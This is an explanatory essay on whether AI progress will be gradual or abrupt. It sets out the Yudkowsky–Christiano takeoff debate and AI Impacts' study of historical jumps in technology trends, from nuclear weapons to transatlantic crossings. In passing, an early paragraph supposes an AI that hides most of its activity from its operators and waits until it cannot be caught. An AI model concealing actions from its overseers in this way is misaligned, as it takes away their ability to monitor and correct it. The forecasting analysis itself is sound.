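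Yudkowsky was willing to grant the first premise, since it is nearly always true in some sense. He called the second a "massively invalid reasoning step" for several reasons. A system built on 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not perform 95% as well as one built on all 20. The surroundings can also have thresholds. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would hold back to avoid getting caught, while one that could hide everything might act. Finally, feedback loops can turn a small difference into a large one. A pile with a k of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001, and Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could have a similar gap.

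The table of neutron counts supports Yudkowsky's point about feedback loops only if enough generations go by. It also shows that the first premise leaves out the time between the worse version and the better one. A quantity that grows exponentially reaches a tenth of its final level 3.3 doubling times before the end. That is between six and seven minutes if the doubling time is two minutes, and it would be 33 nanoseconds in a bomb that doubled its neutrons every 10 nanoseconds. Both have a precursor with a tenth of the effect, but only the precursor that comes minutes ahead is useful as a warning.

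### Aeroplanes and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky tested the second premise on the history of inventions. He wrote that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but that these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He was right, since their 1902 glider already had most of the control system of the 1903 Flyer but no engine. A machine whose wings can lift only 95% of its weight stays on the ground rather than flying 95% as far as one that can lift all of it.

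But the Flyer had almost no effect on travel or war, and was itself a feeble precursor of the aeroplanes that did. Its longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. By October 1905 the brothers could stay up for 39 minutes, and the US Army did not buy an aeroplane until 1909. The Chicago pile was also a feeble precursor. It produced about half a watt on its first day and about 200 watts ten days later, and the first atomic bomb was more than two years away.

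Bitcoin follows the same pattern. Yudkowsky asked which earlier cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions. None did, although programmers had proposed several of the ideas in the late 1990s. But Bitcoin started small, and its early form was the precursor of the trillion-dollar Bitcoin. In May 2010, more than a year after its launch, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. The total value of all bitcoins first reached a trillion dollars in 2021.

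In these cases the second premise fails for designs, because a design with most of the right parts may do nothing. Christiano's conclusion still holds, because the first version that worked was too weak to matter much. He made the same point about AI in 2021. He thought the main question was whether people build the first version of a system before or after it would be "a really really big deal", and he expected them to build it somewhat before.

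How reassuring this is depends on how fast the first working version improves. The Wrights had to build each new aeroplane, and Bitcoin gained users one at a time. But Yudkowsky pointed out that once an AI project gets an exciting result, somebody can give it a hundred times more computing power, and he saw no reason why it should then take years to become dangerous.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example was the chimpanzee. Chimpanzees, he wrote, have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the environment. The 95% is only a figure of speech, because nobody can measure a share of brain technology. But the human and chimpanzee lineages separated only some six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and chimpanzees have made no progress toward spaceflight.

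Christiano called this the best argument for a fast takeoff, though still a weak one. He replied that evolution selects for the survival and reproduction of individuals, not for usefulness, and that the ability of large groups to build a civilisation is almost a fluke side effect. Evolution also selects for short-term benefits, so it will not make an animal better at science even if science would eventually help its descendants. A process can steadily improve the trait it selects for while other traits change very suddenly. Engineers will select AI systems for usefulness, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise steadily. He thought that the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and that anyone who had it in 2018 would almost certainly have gained a decisive advantage over the rest of the world.

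Yudkowsky did not think this explained enough. Evolution works by adding genes, and few of them separate us from chimpanzees. A small change to a brain that had evolved for chimpanzee problems produced one that could also handle nuclear physics. Such changes must therefore exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and an AI developer could come across one. He thought Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress by default.

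In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply and asked, among other things, whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. A reader's comment, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, argued that such changes probably did exist, and that what matters is whether engineers would miss them as evolution did. Evolution had a reason to miss them, since culture brings an animal little immediate benefit.

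The fossil record supports Yudkowsky more than Christiano. *Homo erectus*, one of the intermediate species, had a brain roughly two thirds the size of ours and lasted for well over a million years, but never had anything like a tenth of our impact. But people with brains like ours also had little impact for most of the last 300,000 years, and began to farm only about 10,000 years ago. The brain's large effects came only after knowledge had built up over many generations. That looks more like Fermi's pile just above its threshold than like a bomb, although 10,000 years is very short compared with the millions of years before it.

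Christiano's reply therefore weakens the comparison but doesn't show that AI will be different. It would be stronger if engineers always selected for usefulness, but they often train and test AI systems on narrower measures, such as scores on particular tasks. If a change helps little with those tasks but a lot with everything else, engineers could overlook it for a while, just as evolution did.

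### Predictions that could fail

Each man suspected that the other's view would fit any outcome. Yudkowsky thought that gradualists could count almost any earlier system as the precursor they had predicted. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events would surprise the gradualists but would not say in advance which ones.

In the transcript, an exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky shows how a vague prediction can become testable. Christiano predicted that at some point AI would make people and machines together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow program helped design a chip that let somebody write a research paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said no, because the whole field would have to move twice as fast, including all the delays that AI could not remove. He said that if human gatekeepers held the field up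 forever, his prediction would have been wrong.

A useful claim about precursors has to specify a metric, the share of the final effect that the precursor must reach, and how long before the final version it must reach it. One example is the claim that yearly income from a type of AI product will always have been at least a tenth as large one year earlier. In other words, it will never grow more than tenfold in a year, which a single year's accounts could refute. Fermi's pile would pass a similar test with a lead time of six minutes, when the neutron level rises eightfold, but fail one with a lead time of ten minutes, when it rises by a factor of 32.

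Christiano made several predictions of roughly this kind in 2021. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that most of its growth would come in years when its value less than tripled. He measured growth in logarithms, so that every doubling counts equally. If the value rose a hundredfold by doubling every year for six or seven years, his prediction would hold. It would fail if a single year brought a twentyfold rise, because that year would account for 65% of the growth. He also said he would be surprised if a research budget produced something worth much more than it had cost, and that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total investment in AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

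Yudkowsky offered less, describing his own story in a comment on the transcript as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". He agreed that if AI clearly caused world output to grow by 10% in a year, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's story. He asked whether anything that sounded like his own story could be observed before the end of the world, but Christiano had only tentative suggestions, and they settled on nothing that night. Yudkowsky said his more confident claims were about a later stage, when AI had gone well beyond human abilities.

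The charge that a view fits any outcome is therefore more serious for Yudkowsky than for Christiano. Yudkowsky's view could still be true, since a bomb also looks ordinary until it explodes. But as Christiano told him, a view that makes the same predictions as its rival until the last moment should not get credit for predicting events before then. The two eventually found that their forecasts differed on how soon an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

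## Steady improvement and abrupt replacement

Steady progress can have abrupt effects even without a feedback loop like the one in Fermi's pile. A new technology that improves faster than the one in use will eventually overtake it. The moment when this happens is a *crossover*.

In the invented example below, the old technology starts at 100 and improves by 2% a year, while the new one starts at 10 and improves by 20% a year.

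| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technology | 100 | 110 | 122 | 135 | 149 | 164 |
| New technology | 10 | 25 | 62 | 154 | 383 | 954 |
| Better of the two | 100 | 110 | 122 | 154 | 383 | 954 |
| Total | 110 | 135 | 184 | 289 | 532 | 1,118 |
| Growth of the total over the next year | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.1% | 11.6% | 15.0% | 17.4% |

The old technology starts ten times ahead, and its lead shrinks by a factor of 1.2/1.02 each year, so the curves meet after ln 10/ln(1.2/1.02) = 14.2 years. The best available performance is the larger of the two curves, so it grows by 2% a year until they meet and by 20% a year from then on. Its slope changes abruptly at the crossover, but its level doesn't jump. Someone who recorded only the best performance would have seen no sign of the change in 14 years of data, but if they had also recorded the inferior technology, they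 could have calculated the date in year 1.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary of AI Impacts' search for jumps in past technology, Grace (2020) suspects that altitude records have a corner of this kind. The heights rockets reached rose steadily from far below the record, and the overall record began to rise faster when rockets passed everything else.

The total of the two curves changes more gently. If s is the new technology's share of the total, the total grows at (1 − s) × 2% + s × 20% a year, so growth speeds up as the share rises. The share follows an S-curve. Going from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold increase in the ratio of new to old, which takes 27 years at these growth rates.

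Christiano expected AI to follow this pattern. In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he described total output as x + y, where y, the contribution from AI, grows faster than x, the contribution from people. He predicted a "somewhat rapid change in derivative" around the time the two became equal. The speed of this change depends on how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which he guessed would be about a year rather than a few weeks. If x stays constant and y doubles every year, AI's share of output rises from 10% to 90% in a little over six years. With weekly doubling, it takes a little over six weeks.

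He thought a doubling time of weeks or less was implausible at that stage because AI would overtake people when it was improving about as fast as they were. He argued that an AI that could double its abilities in ten seconds would already be ahead. He compared this to human culture, which he said overtook biological evolution when it became equally fast.

Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory that had happened, and what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would measure. Christiano suggested the falling amount of computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of results from a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. Christiano's argument depends on a common measure of human and machine progress, and on the machine's contribution counting while it is still small. He expected that a faster-improving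 competitor would usually enter a field when it was slightly worse than its predecessor. If a competitor could not enter until it was much better, progress would jump.

### Aeroplanes and the Atlantic record

Some technologies have to meet a requirement on one dimension before their progress on another counts. An aeroplane that is faster than a ship cannot set a record for crossing the Atlantic unless it can fly all the way across.

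In June 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, they averaged 106 knots, about four times the record for ocean liners. This jump in speed was one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' collection.

But aeroplanes themselves did not suddenly become four times faster. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean, aeroplanes would have started out about as fast as ships, as Christiano's bet requires. Instead, they improved for 16 years before affecting the Atlantic record. In 1913 the French racing pilot Maurice Prévost flew at 110 knots, slightly faster than Alcock and Brown's average.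 AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and finds only one sizeable jump, in 1956.

Someone who followed the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the jump. Wilbur Wright flew 77 miles without landing on the last day of 1908, and Géo Fourny flew 628 miles in September 1912. Range was doubling about every 15 months, and at that rate an aeroplane could have covered the 1,900 miles from Newfoundland to Ireland in the second half of 1914. People at the time also expected a crossing. In 1913 the *Daily Mail* offered a prize for the first one, and the American manufacturer Glenn Curtiss built a flying boat for an attempt in August 1914, with a stop in the Azores, but the First World War broke out before the flight.

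The size of the jump was harder to predict, because the aeroplanes with the longest range were not the fastest. Fourny averaged only about 41 knots. In 1912 a careful forecaster might have expected the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic to be one and a half to four times as fast as the liners.

Regular passengers had to wait much longer to cross by air. *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833 – 1952*, a page from The Geography of Transport Systems, reports that regular commercial flights across the Atlantic began only after the Second World War, and that jets cut the journey to about seven hours in 1958. Liners were still the main way to cross in the 1950s and were obsolete by the end of the 1960s. A single crossing with two men required range, but replacing the liners also required safety, comfort and affordable tickets. Planes therefore took the speed record some forty years before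 they carried most of the passengers. A faster vehicle may also never take over. Concorde crossed at more than 1,000 knots in 1973, but it stopped flying in 2003 without having replaced slower jets.

### The missile that could not be slow

The next large jump was in the speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic. Before 1957 the fastest means was an aeroplane, with a record of 288 knots. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots, with considerable uncertainty.

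A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone. If we ignore the air and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance

R = v²/g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. To cross 3,000 kilometres of ocean, it needs a launch speed of √(gR), or about 5.4 kilometres per second. Its horizontal speed is then 5.4/√2 = 3.8 kilometres per second, or about 7,500 knots. Allowing for the curvature of the Earth reduces this to about 6,500. A missile could not cross the Atlantic a little faster than an aeroplane, because a missile that slow would not reach the other side. AI Impacts calculates that even at a horizontal speed of 2,314 knots, eight times the old record, a missile would come down within 300 kilometres.

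That is close to the range of the German V-2 rocket of 1944, which was already much faster than any aeroplane. Like the early aeroplanes, it could not cross the Atlantic, so its speed did not count towards the record. The V-2 could reach about 320 kilometres and the Soviet R-5 of 1953 could reach 1,200, so range was doubling roughly every five years. Extending that trend predicts a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres in about 1959, but the real one came two years earlier and flew much further. Few people outside the Soviet programme had those figures, but Grace's general point holds. Anyone who saw that rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds could have predicted a jump in the Atlantic record. They could also have predicted its approximate size, because a missile's speed, unlike an aeroplane's, is determined by its range. There would have been no jump only if aeroplanes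 had reached similar speeds first.

These predictions are much easier to make in hindsight, when we know which competitor to follow. After the conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that new technologies often appear as unprecedented prototypes within large fields, because nobody had been investing heavily in the right part of the field. The Wrights' spending, for example, was tiny compared with total spending on transport. Yudkowsky also thought that the most dangerous kind of AI might begin with no great advantage on popular tasks but improve much faster on some less popular ones. Such a system would be like the aeroplane before 1919, and only people measuring the less popular tasks would anticipate its rise.

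### Horses and engines

In *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, uses the replacement of horses to explain what it was like to watch AI take over part of his job. He writes that engines were invented in 1700 and improved by about 20% a decade for the next two centuries. For the first 120 years, this made no difference to horses. Between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared. Jones concludes that engines improved steadily but became equivalent to horses suddenly.

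US government counts of the animals and tractors on farms show a slower change:

| Year | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules, millions | 25 | 19 | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Tractors, millions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Jones's figure of 25 million horses in 1920 agrees with these counts if it includes mules. But the number fell by only about 60% between 1930 and 1950, and it took from 1920 to 1960 to fall by nearly 90%. The decline sped up, from about 3% a year in the 1920s and 1930s to 6% in the 1940s and 9% in the 1950s. Jones's comparison still holds with the corrected dates, though the contrast is less dramatic. At 20% a decade, engines would have become only about twice as good in the forty years when most of the horses disappeared.

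Engines increased the demand for horses in the nineteenth century. Railways brought more goods to towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. The country had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and roughly six times as many in 1920. An early steam engine could pump out a mine, but it weighed several tonnes and could not pull a plough across soft ground. Engines had to become light and cheap enough for farm work before their other improvements mattered to farmers.

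Even then, farmers did not all switch together. Suppose the cost of using a tractor falls by 5% a year relative to the cost of using horses, and a large, flat farm can afford to switch at twice the cost that a small, hilly farm can. The large farm will switch about 14 years before the small one. In general, the time between the first and last buyers is ln r divided by the yearly rate at which the new technology gets cheaper, where r is what the first buyers can pay divided by what the last can pay. A replacement is abrupt if buyers have similar needs or if costs fall quickly.

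Christiano cited the car as an example of gradual replacement, since people built many bad cars before they built usable ones. One reader disagreed, arguing that early cars attracted little attention or investment and barely affected the use of horses until they suddenly became good enough to replace them. On this view, the weakness of a new technology makes a sudden takeover more likely, because few people invest in it while it is bad, and when they finally do, it has a lot of room to improve.

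Heavy investment helped make cars cheaper. Ford's Model T cost $850 in 1908 and less than $300 by 1925, after the company had built huge factories to make it. But the early growth in car numbers was already a warning. The United States had about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, 470,000 in 1910 and 9.2 million in 1920. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth between 1900 and 1920 had happened by 1910, decades before the steep fall in horse numbers. The owner of a carriage works could still easily have dismissed cars in 1910, when there was only one for every fifty horses and mules on farms.

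### Computer chess

Chess players have a numerical measure of skill, the *Elo rating*. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, their expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Jones writes that computers have improved by 50 Elo points a year since 1985. Grace also found the record of computer chess very smooth, so smooth that a single result four years ahead of the trend stood out.

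For a computer that gains 50 points a year on a person whose skill stays the same, the formula gives these expected scores:

| Years before or after equality | −20 | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer's lead in Elo points | −1,000 | −750 | −500 | −250 | 0 | 250 | 500 |
| Computer's expected score | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% | 19% | 50% | 81% | 95% |

Every column adds the same 250 rating points. Early on, five years of progress raises the computer's score by one percentage point, but the last five years before equality raise it by 31. A chess player who judged computers by their results against people rather than their ratings would have seen almost no improvement for years and then a rapid rise.

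Jones claims that a human grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. His own rate of progress is too slow for that. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points, so going from 90% to 10% takes about 763 points. At 50 points a year, that is a little over 15 years. In ten years, the grandmaster's score would have fallen from 90% to only about 34%. (Winning 90% of games is also harder than scoring 90%, because grandmasters draw often.)

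The starting date is wrong as well. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior scored half the points in a tournament against nine grandmasters, most of them among the best in the world. A better date for human dominance is 1985, when Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. By 2005 a computer called Hydra could beat Michael Adams, a top-ten player, by 5.5 points to 0.5. The change therefore took up to 20 years, much closer to the 15 that the formula predicts than to Jones's ten.

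A player's chance of winning a long match can change much faster than the chance of winning a single game. A player with a 70-point lead in Elo rating has about a 60% chance of winning each game if there are no draws, and about a 97% chance of winning a match of 100 games. A computer that gains 50 points a year would go from 70 points behind to 70 points ahead, and so from almost certain defeat in such a match to almost certain victory, in less than three years.

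### What would slow a replacement down

In the cases of the Atlantic, the horse and the chessboard, the newer technology improved fairly steadily while its use or rank changed faster. How much faster depended largely on how easily people could switch. A chess player can install a new program in minutes, but a farmer who has just bought a young horse can expect it to work for fifteen years or more, and also has harness and fodder for it. Even if all farmers had begun to prefer tractors on the same day, many would have waited for their horses to grow old before switching.

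Jones's own experience was at the fast end. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff at Anthropic were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. The company's AI system, Claude, began answering some of them that December, and six months later 80% of the questions he used to get had stopped coming. Claude was by then answering 30,000 questions a month, so most of its work was in addition to what the staff had been doing. This is one employee's account of one task at the company that makes the system. The new employees also had no equipment to replace and could start asking Claude at any time.

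People and machines may also do better together than either would alone, at least for a while. In 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs, although the best computers could already beat almost anyone. Christiano predicted something similar for AI. He expected that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will be contributing only modestly to it, so their departure will not cause a jump. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how Go programs overtook human players. The chess tournament supports Christiano, but only for work in which a person can add something without slowing the machine down.

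If AI has to wait for a person, its improvements can build up unnoticed. Suppose a project takes ten days, nine for design and one for human approval. If AI cuts the design work to a tenth of a day, the project still takes 1.1 days, and further improvements in the AI make almost no difference. If the approval step then disappears, the project immediately becomes eleven times faster. Yudkowsky thought vaccines were already limited by approval, since people could design one in a day but took far longer to get permission to sell it.

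A required approval therefore keeps progress from showing in the results until something removes the obstacle, much as the width of the Atlantic did. Christiano accepted that this could happen to AI research. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and "then one day they become willing".

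## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

The Atlantic crossings of 1919 and 1957 show that a record can jump, but two cases are too few to show how common jumps are. To find out, AI Impacts collected many more in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which grew over five years to cover 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the brightness of lamps. Katja Grace, who led the work, explained why it matters for AI in Filan's interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). If somebody claims that AI will probably make a huge jump, she said, it is natural to check whether other technologies make huge jumps, and then whether anything about AI would make it more prone to them. Other technologies also have far more history to study.

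### From a record to a number of years

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt change. To find them, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered readers a bounty, and searched for images of graphs that looked abrupt (AI Impacts, 2019). They left around fifty unfinished or untouched. For the rest, they chose metrics for which they could find data and compiled the best known performance at each date.

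They then needed a past rate of progress to compare each new record with. A researcher judged whether the data up to that point fitted a straight line or an exponential, and when the current trend had begun. The past rate was the average rate between the first and last points of that trend. The researchers made these judgments again at every new point, so several years of unusually fast progress could persuade them that a new trend had started.

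The size of a jump, in years, is

(progress since the last point ÷ past rate) − years since the last point.

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years ago it stood at 600, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At 2 units a year, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is equal to 95 years of progress at the old rate.

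Because of the subtraction, progress that only makes up for a pause does not count. If the metric had stayed at 600 for a century before rising to 800, the size of the jump would be 100 − 100 = 0 years.

For an exponential trend, the calculation uses logarithms. Suppose the same metric had started at 100 and taken 250 years to reach 600. A straight line through those two points rises by 2 units a year, as before. An exponential through them grows by 0.72% a year and would need only 40 years to get from 600 to 800. The same data then give a jump of 35 years instead of 95.

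AI Impacts calls a jump *moderate* if it equals between 10 and 100 years of earlier progress, and *large* if it equals at least 100. A jump is *robust* if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. A large jump may not be robust if the earlier data are sparse or erratic, because nobody could have confidently predicted where the trend was heading.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

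Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large jump. The trends had 88 jumps altogether, of which 20 were robust and 14 were both robust and large. Only ten events caused those 14 jumps, since one event can cause jumps in several metrics.

| Event | Metric | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
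| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
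| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

On average, 14% of the total progress in a trend came from large robust jumps. Most trends had no such jumps, and in the 12 that had at least one, the jumps accounted for an average of 38% of the progress.

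The researchers looked for cases that seemed abrupt, so these frequencies do not apply to technology in general. AI Impacts treats them as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Even this bound could be too low, since the data for some trends cover only short periods and may miss jumps at other times. The choice of metrics also affected the list, as four of the ten events came from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic.

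Grace still found more jumps than she had expected. AI Impacts had earlier verified around five jumps of more than about ten years and concluded that they were rare on "natural and desirable metrics". Good cases had been hard to find, which Grace took as a sign that few existed. But the researchers later came across many jumps where they had not been looking for them, which suggested that they were not very good at searching. Using a more systematic method, they also found many jumps that looked unremarkable on a graph.

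### When the answer depends on the question

The size of a jump depends on the exact metric. The figure of 2,085 years for the first telegraph cable is for a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words. At the speed of Queen Victoria's greeting, such a message would have taken about four hours, compared with nine days on the fastest ship. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

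The size of a jump in years can depend heavily on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, the *Great Eastern*, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of every kind, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. Compared with an exponential trend in their size, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth rate had been rising, and a hyperbola fitted the data better. On that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size.

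The *Great Eastern* could hardly have been more years ahead of the hyperbolic trend, because the hyperbola went to infinity in the late 1860s. A forecaster who used that trend in 1858 would not have found the ship especially surprising, but would have been badly wrong about what came next, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The forecaster Nuño Sempere studied the ship independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He found that no passenger ship exceeded its length of 211 metres until 1899, and put the jump at about 40 years. This method needs no assumption about the trend, but nobody can use it until someone breaks the record.

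AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in land speed records when it compared them with a single straight line, but it found four jumps of 12 to 25 years when it divided the history into several shorter lines. The fastest progress came when jet-propelled cars took over. Between October 1964 and November 1965, rival drivers raised the record from 413 to 601 miles an hour. The record had risen by an average of less than six miles an hour each year since 1898, so they made more than thirty years of progress in thirteen months. But they did it in seven steps, and the largest, 58 miles an hour, equaled only about nine years of progress at the average rate up to that point. If one driver had raised the record from 413 to 601 in a single step, it would have been a clear jump.

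Sempere also measured the time needed to travel around the world. He did the calculation once with the number of days and once with its logarithm, which treats every halving of the time as equal progress.

| Year | What changed | Jump measured in days | Jump measured in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later sailors followed the first explorers | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replaced expeditions | 740 years | 1,986 years |
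| 1931 | Aeroplanes replaced ships and trains | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth | 1 year | 27.5 years |

On the first measure, a straight-line trend, the first human spaceflight was almost exactly on schedule. Aircraft had been cutting the journey by about six hours a year, and Gagarin's flight cut it by 31 hours. But a straight line soon predicts negative journey times, so the logarithm is the better choice here.

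### Nuclear weapons, penicillin and the cotton gin

Nuclear weapons are the largest jump in the table. Chemists compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. According to Grace, this ratio rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. With those round figures, an exponential trend would have needed another 5,600 years to reach that level, close to AI Impacts' own estimate of 7,000, and a linear trend would have needed about three million. The jump is enormous on either trend, so the choice between them matters much less than it did for the *Great Eastern*.

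The choice of metric still matters. The project that built the bombs cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and the researchers found no clear sign that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply than ordinary bombs, although their evidence was weak. Energy per weight was the metric to follow for predicting whether one aeroplane could destroy a city, but the trend in cost was more useful to a government deciding how much destruction it could afford. That cost may not have fallen suddenly at all.

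Other famous inventions produced no large robust jump on any metric that AI Impacts tried. Penicillin was an important treatment for syphilis, so the researchers looked at American cases and deaths from the disease. Deaths became much rarer around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before it could have been in wide use. Penicillin may not have cured many more of the patients who took it than the previous drug had, but it was much less unpleasant to take, which made people more likely to get treated. The researchers therefore also considered the total burden of treatment, including side effects, but this had already been improving quickly, as doctors had still been giving patients mercury a few decades earlier.

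Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing the seeds from cotton, was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but the data are too poor for that jump to count as robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead, but that may only be because records of the machines in between are missing. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it.

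Penicillin and the cotton gin may have changed the world without causing a jump in these metrics, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong metrics. Either way, an invention's fame doesn't reliably show whether progress jumped.

### Jumps and faster progress afterwards

Grace noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace judged by eye that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the Fairey Delta 2 jet was 19 years ahead of the trend when it broke the airspeed record in 1956. The record had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, and afterward it rose by 129 miles an hour each year.

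If the same held for AI, a sudden advance would be a reason to expect more fast progress. A government that expected the old rate to resume after such an advance would probably respond too weakly and too late.

But part of this connection comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity with no resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramics of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. One year at the new rate brings as much progress as 14 years at the old one. If the first new record came a year after the change, it would therefore count as a jump of about 13 years, even if progress had only sped up to the new rate. This cannot explain the 140-year jump of 1987, when the record went from about 35 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, but it could explain many of the moderate jumps. Grace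 called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking.

The faster progress can also end abruptly. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians broke the height record four more times in about a hundred years and reached 146 metres. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

### Which metrics count

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how close they came to the purpose of the activity. A *feature*, such as a ship's size or a lamp's brightness, is desirable but is not the main purpose. A *performance* metric, such as how well a drug cures a disease, measures roughly the purpose itself. The researchers separated features of usable products from more technical features, such as the energy of a particle accelerator.

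| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Features of products jumped far more often than anything else, possibly because engineers can improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which German forces used to shell Paris in 1918, could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But its shells were small, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun years earlier if anyone had been willing to give up so much for range. Similarly, the owners of the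 *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years.

For AI, this pattern would mean that scores on particular tests could jump while the overall usefulness of the systems rose more steadily. A developer can improve one score by neglecting others, but can't improve them all that way. But the evidence for smooth progress in overall performance is thin, because it comes from only six trends. AI Impacts had just three metrics that took account of costs as well as benefits. None of them jumped, but they were so hard to measure that the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

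Christiano, Yudkowsky and several others argued about the relevance of this evidence in a later session of their 2021 conversations. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined an undiscovered algorithm that could reason as well as a human scientist without vast computing power. He argued that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and that we shouldn't expect a world that contains it to have more sudden increases in the length of bridges. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared studying bridges to watching the first humans evolve and using how high various species can fly to predict whether an animal would ever leave the atmosphere.

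Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI forecasts at Open Philanthropy, replied that the study did not depend on AI resembling a bridge. She thought its question was how often, when people put a lot of resources into improving something, somebody finds an innovation that makes it much better. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought the results showed that a few powerful new ideas seldom account for most of the progress in a field where many people work.

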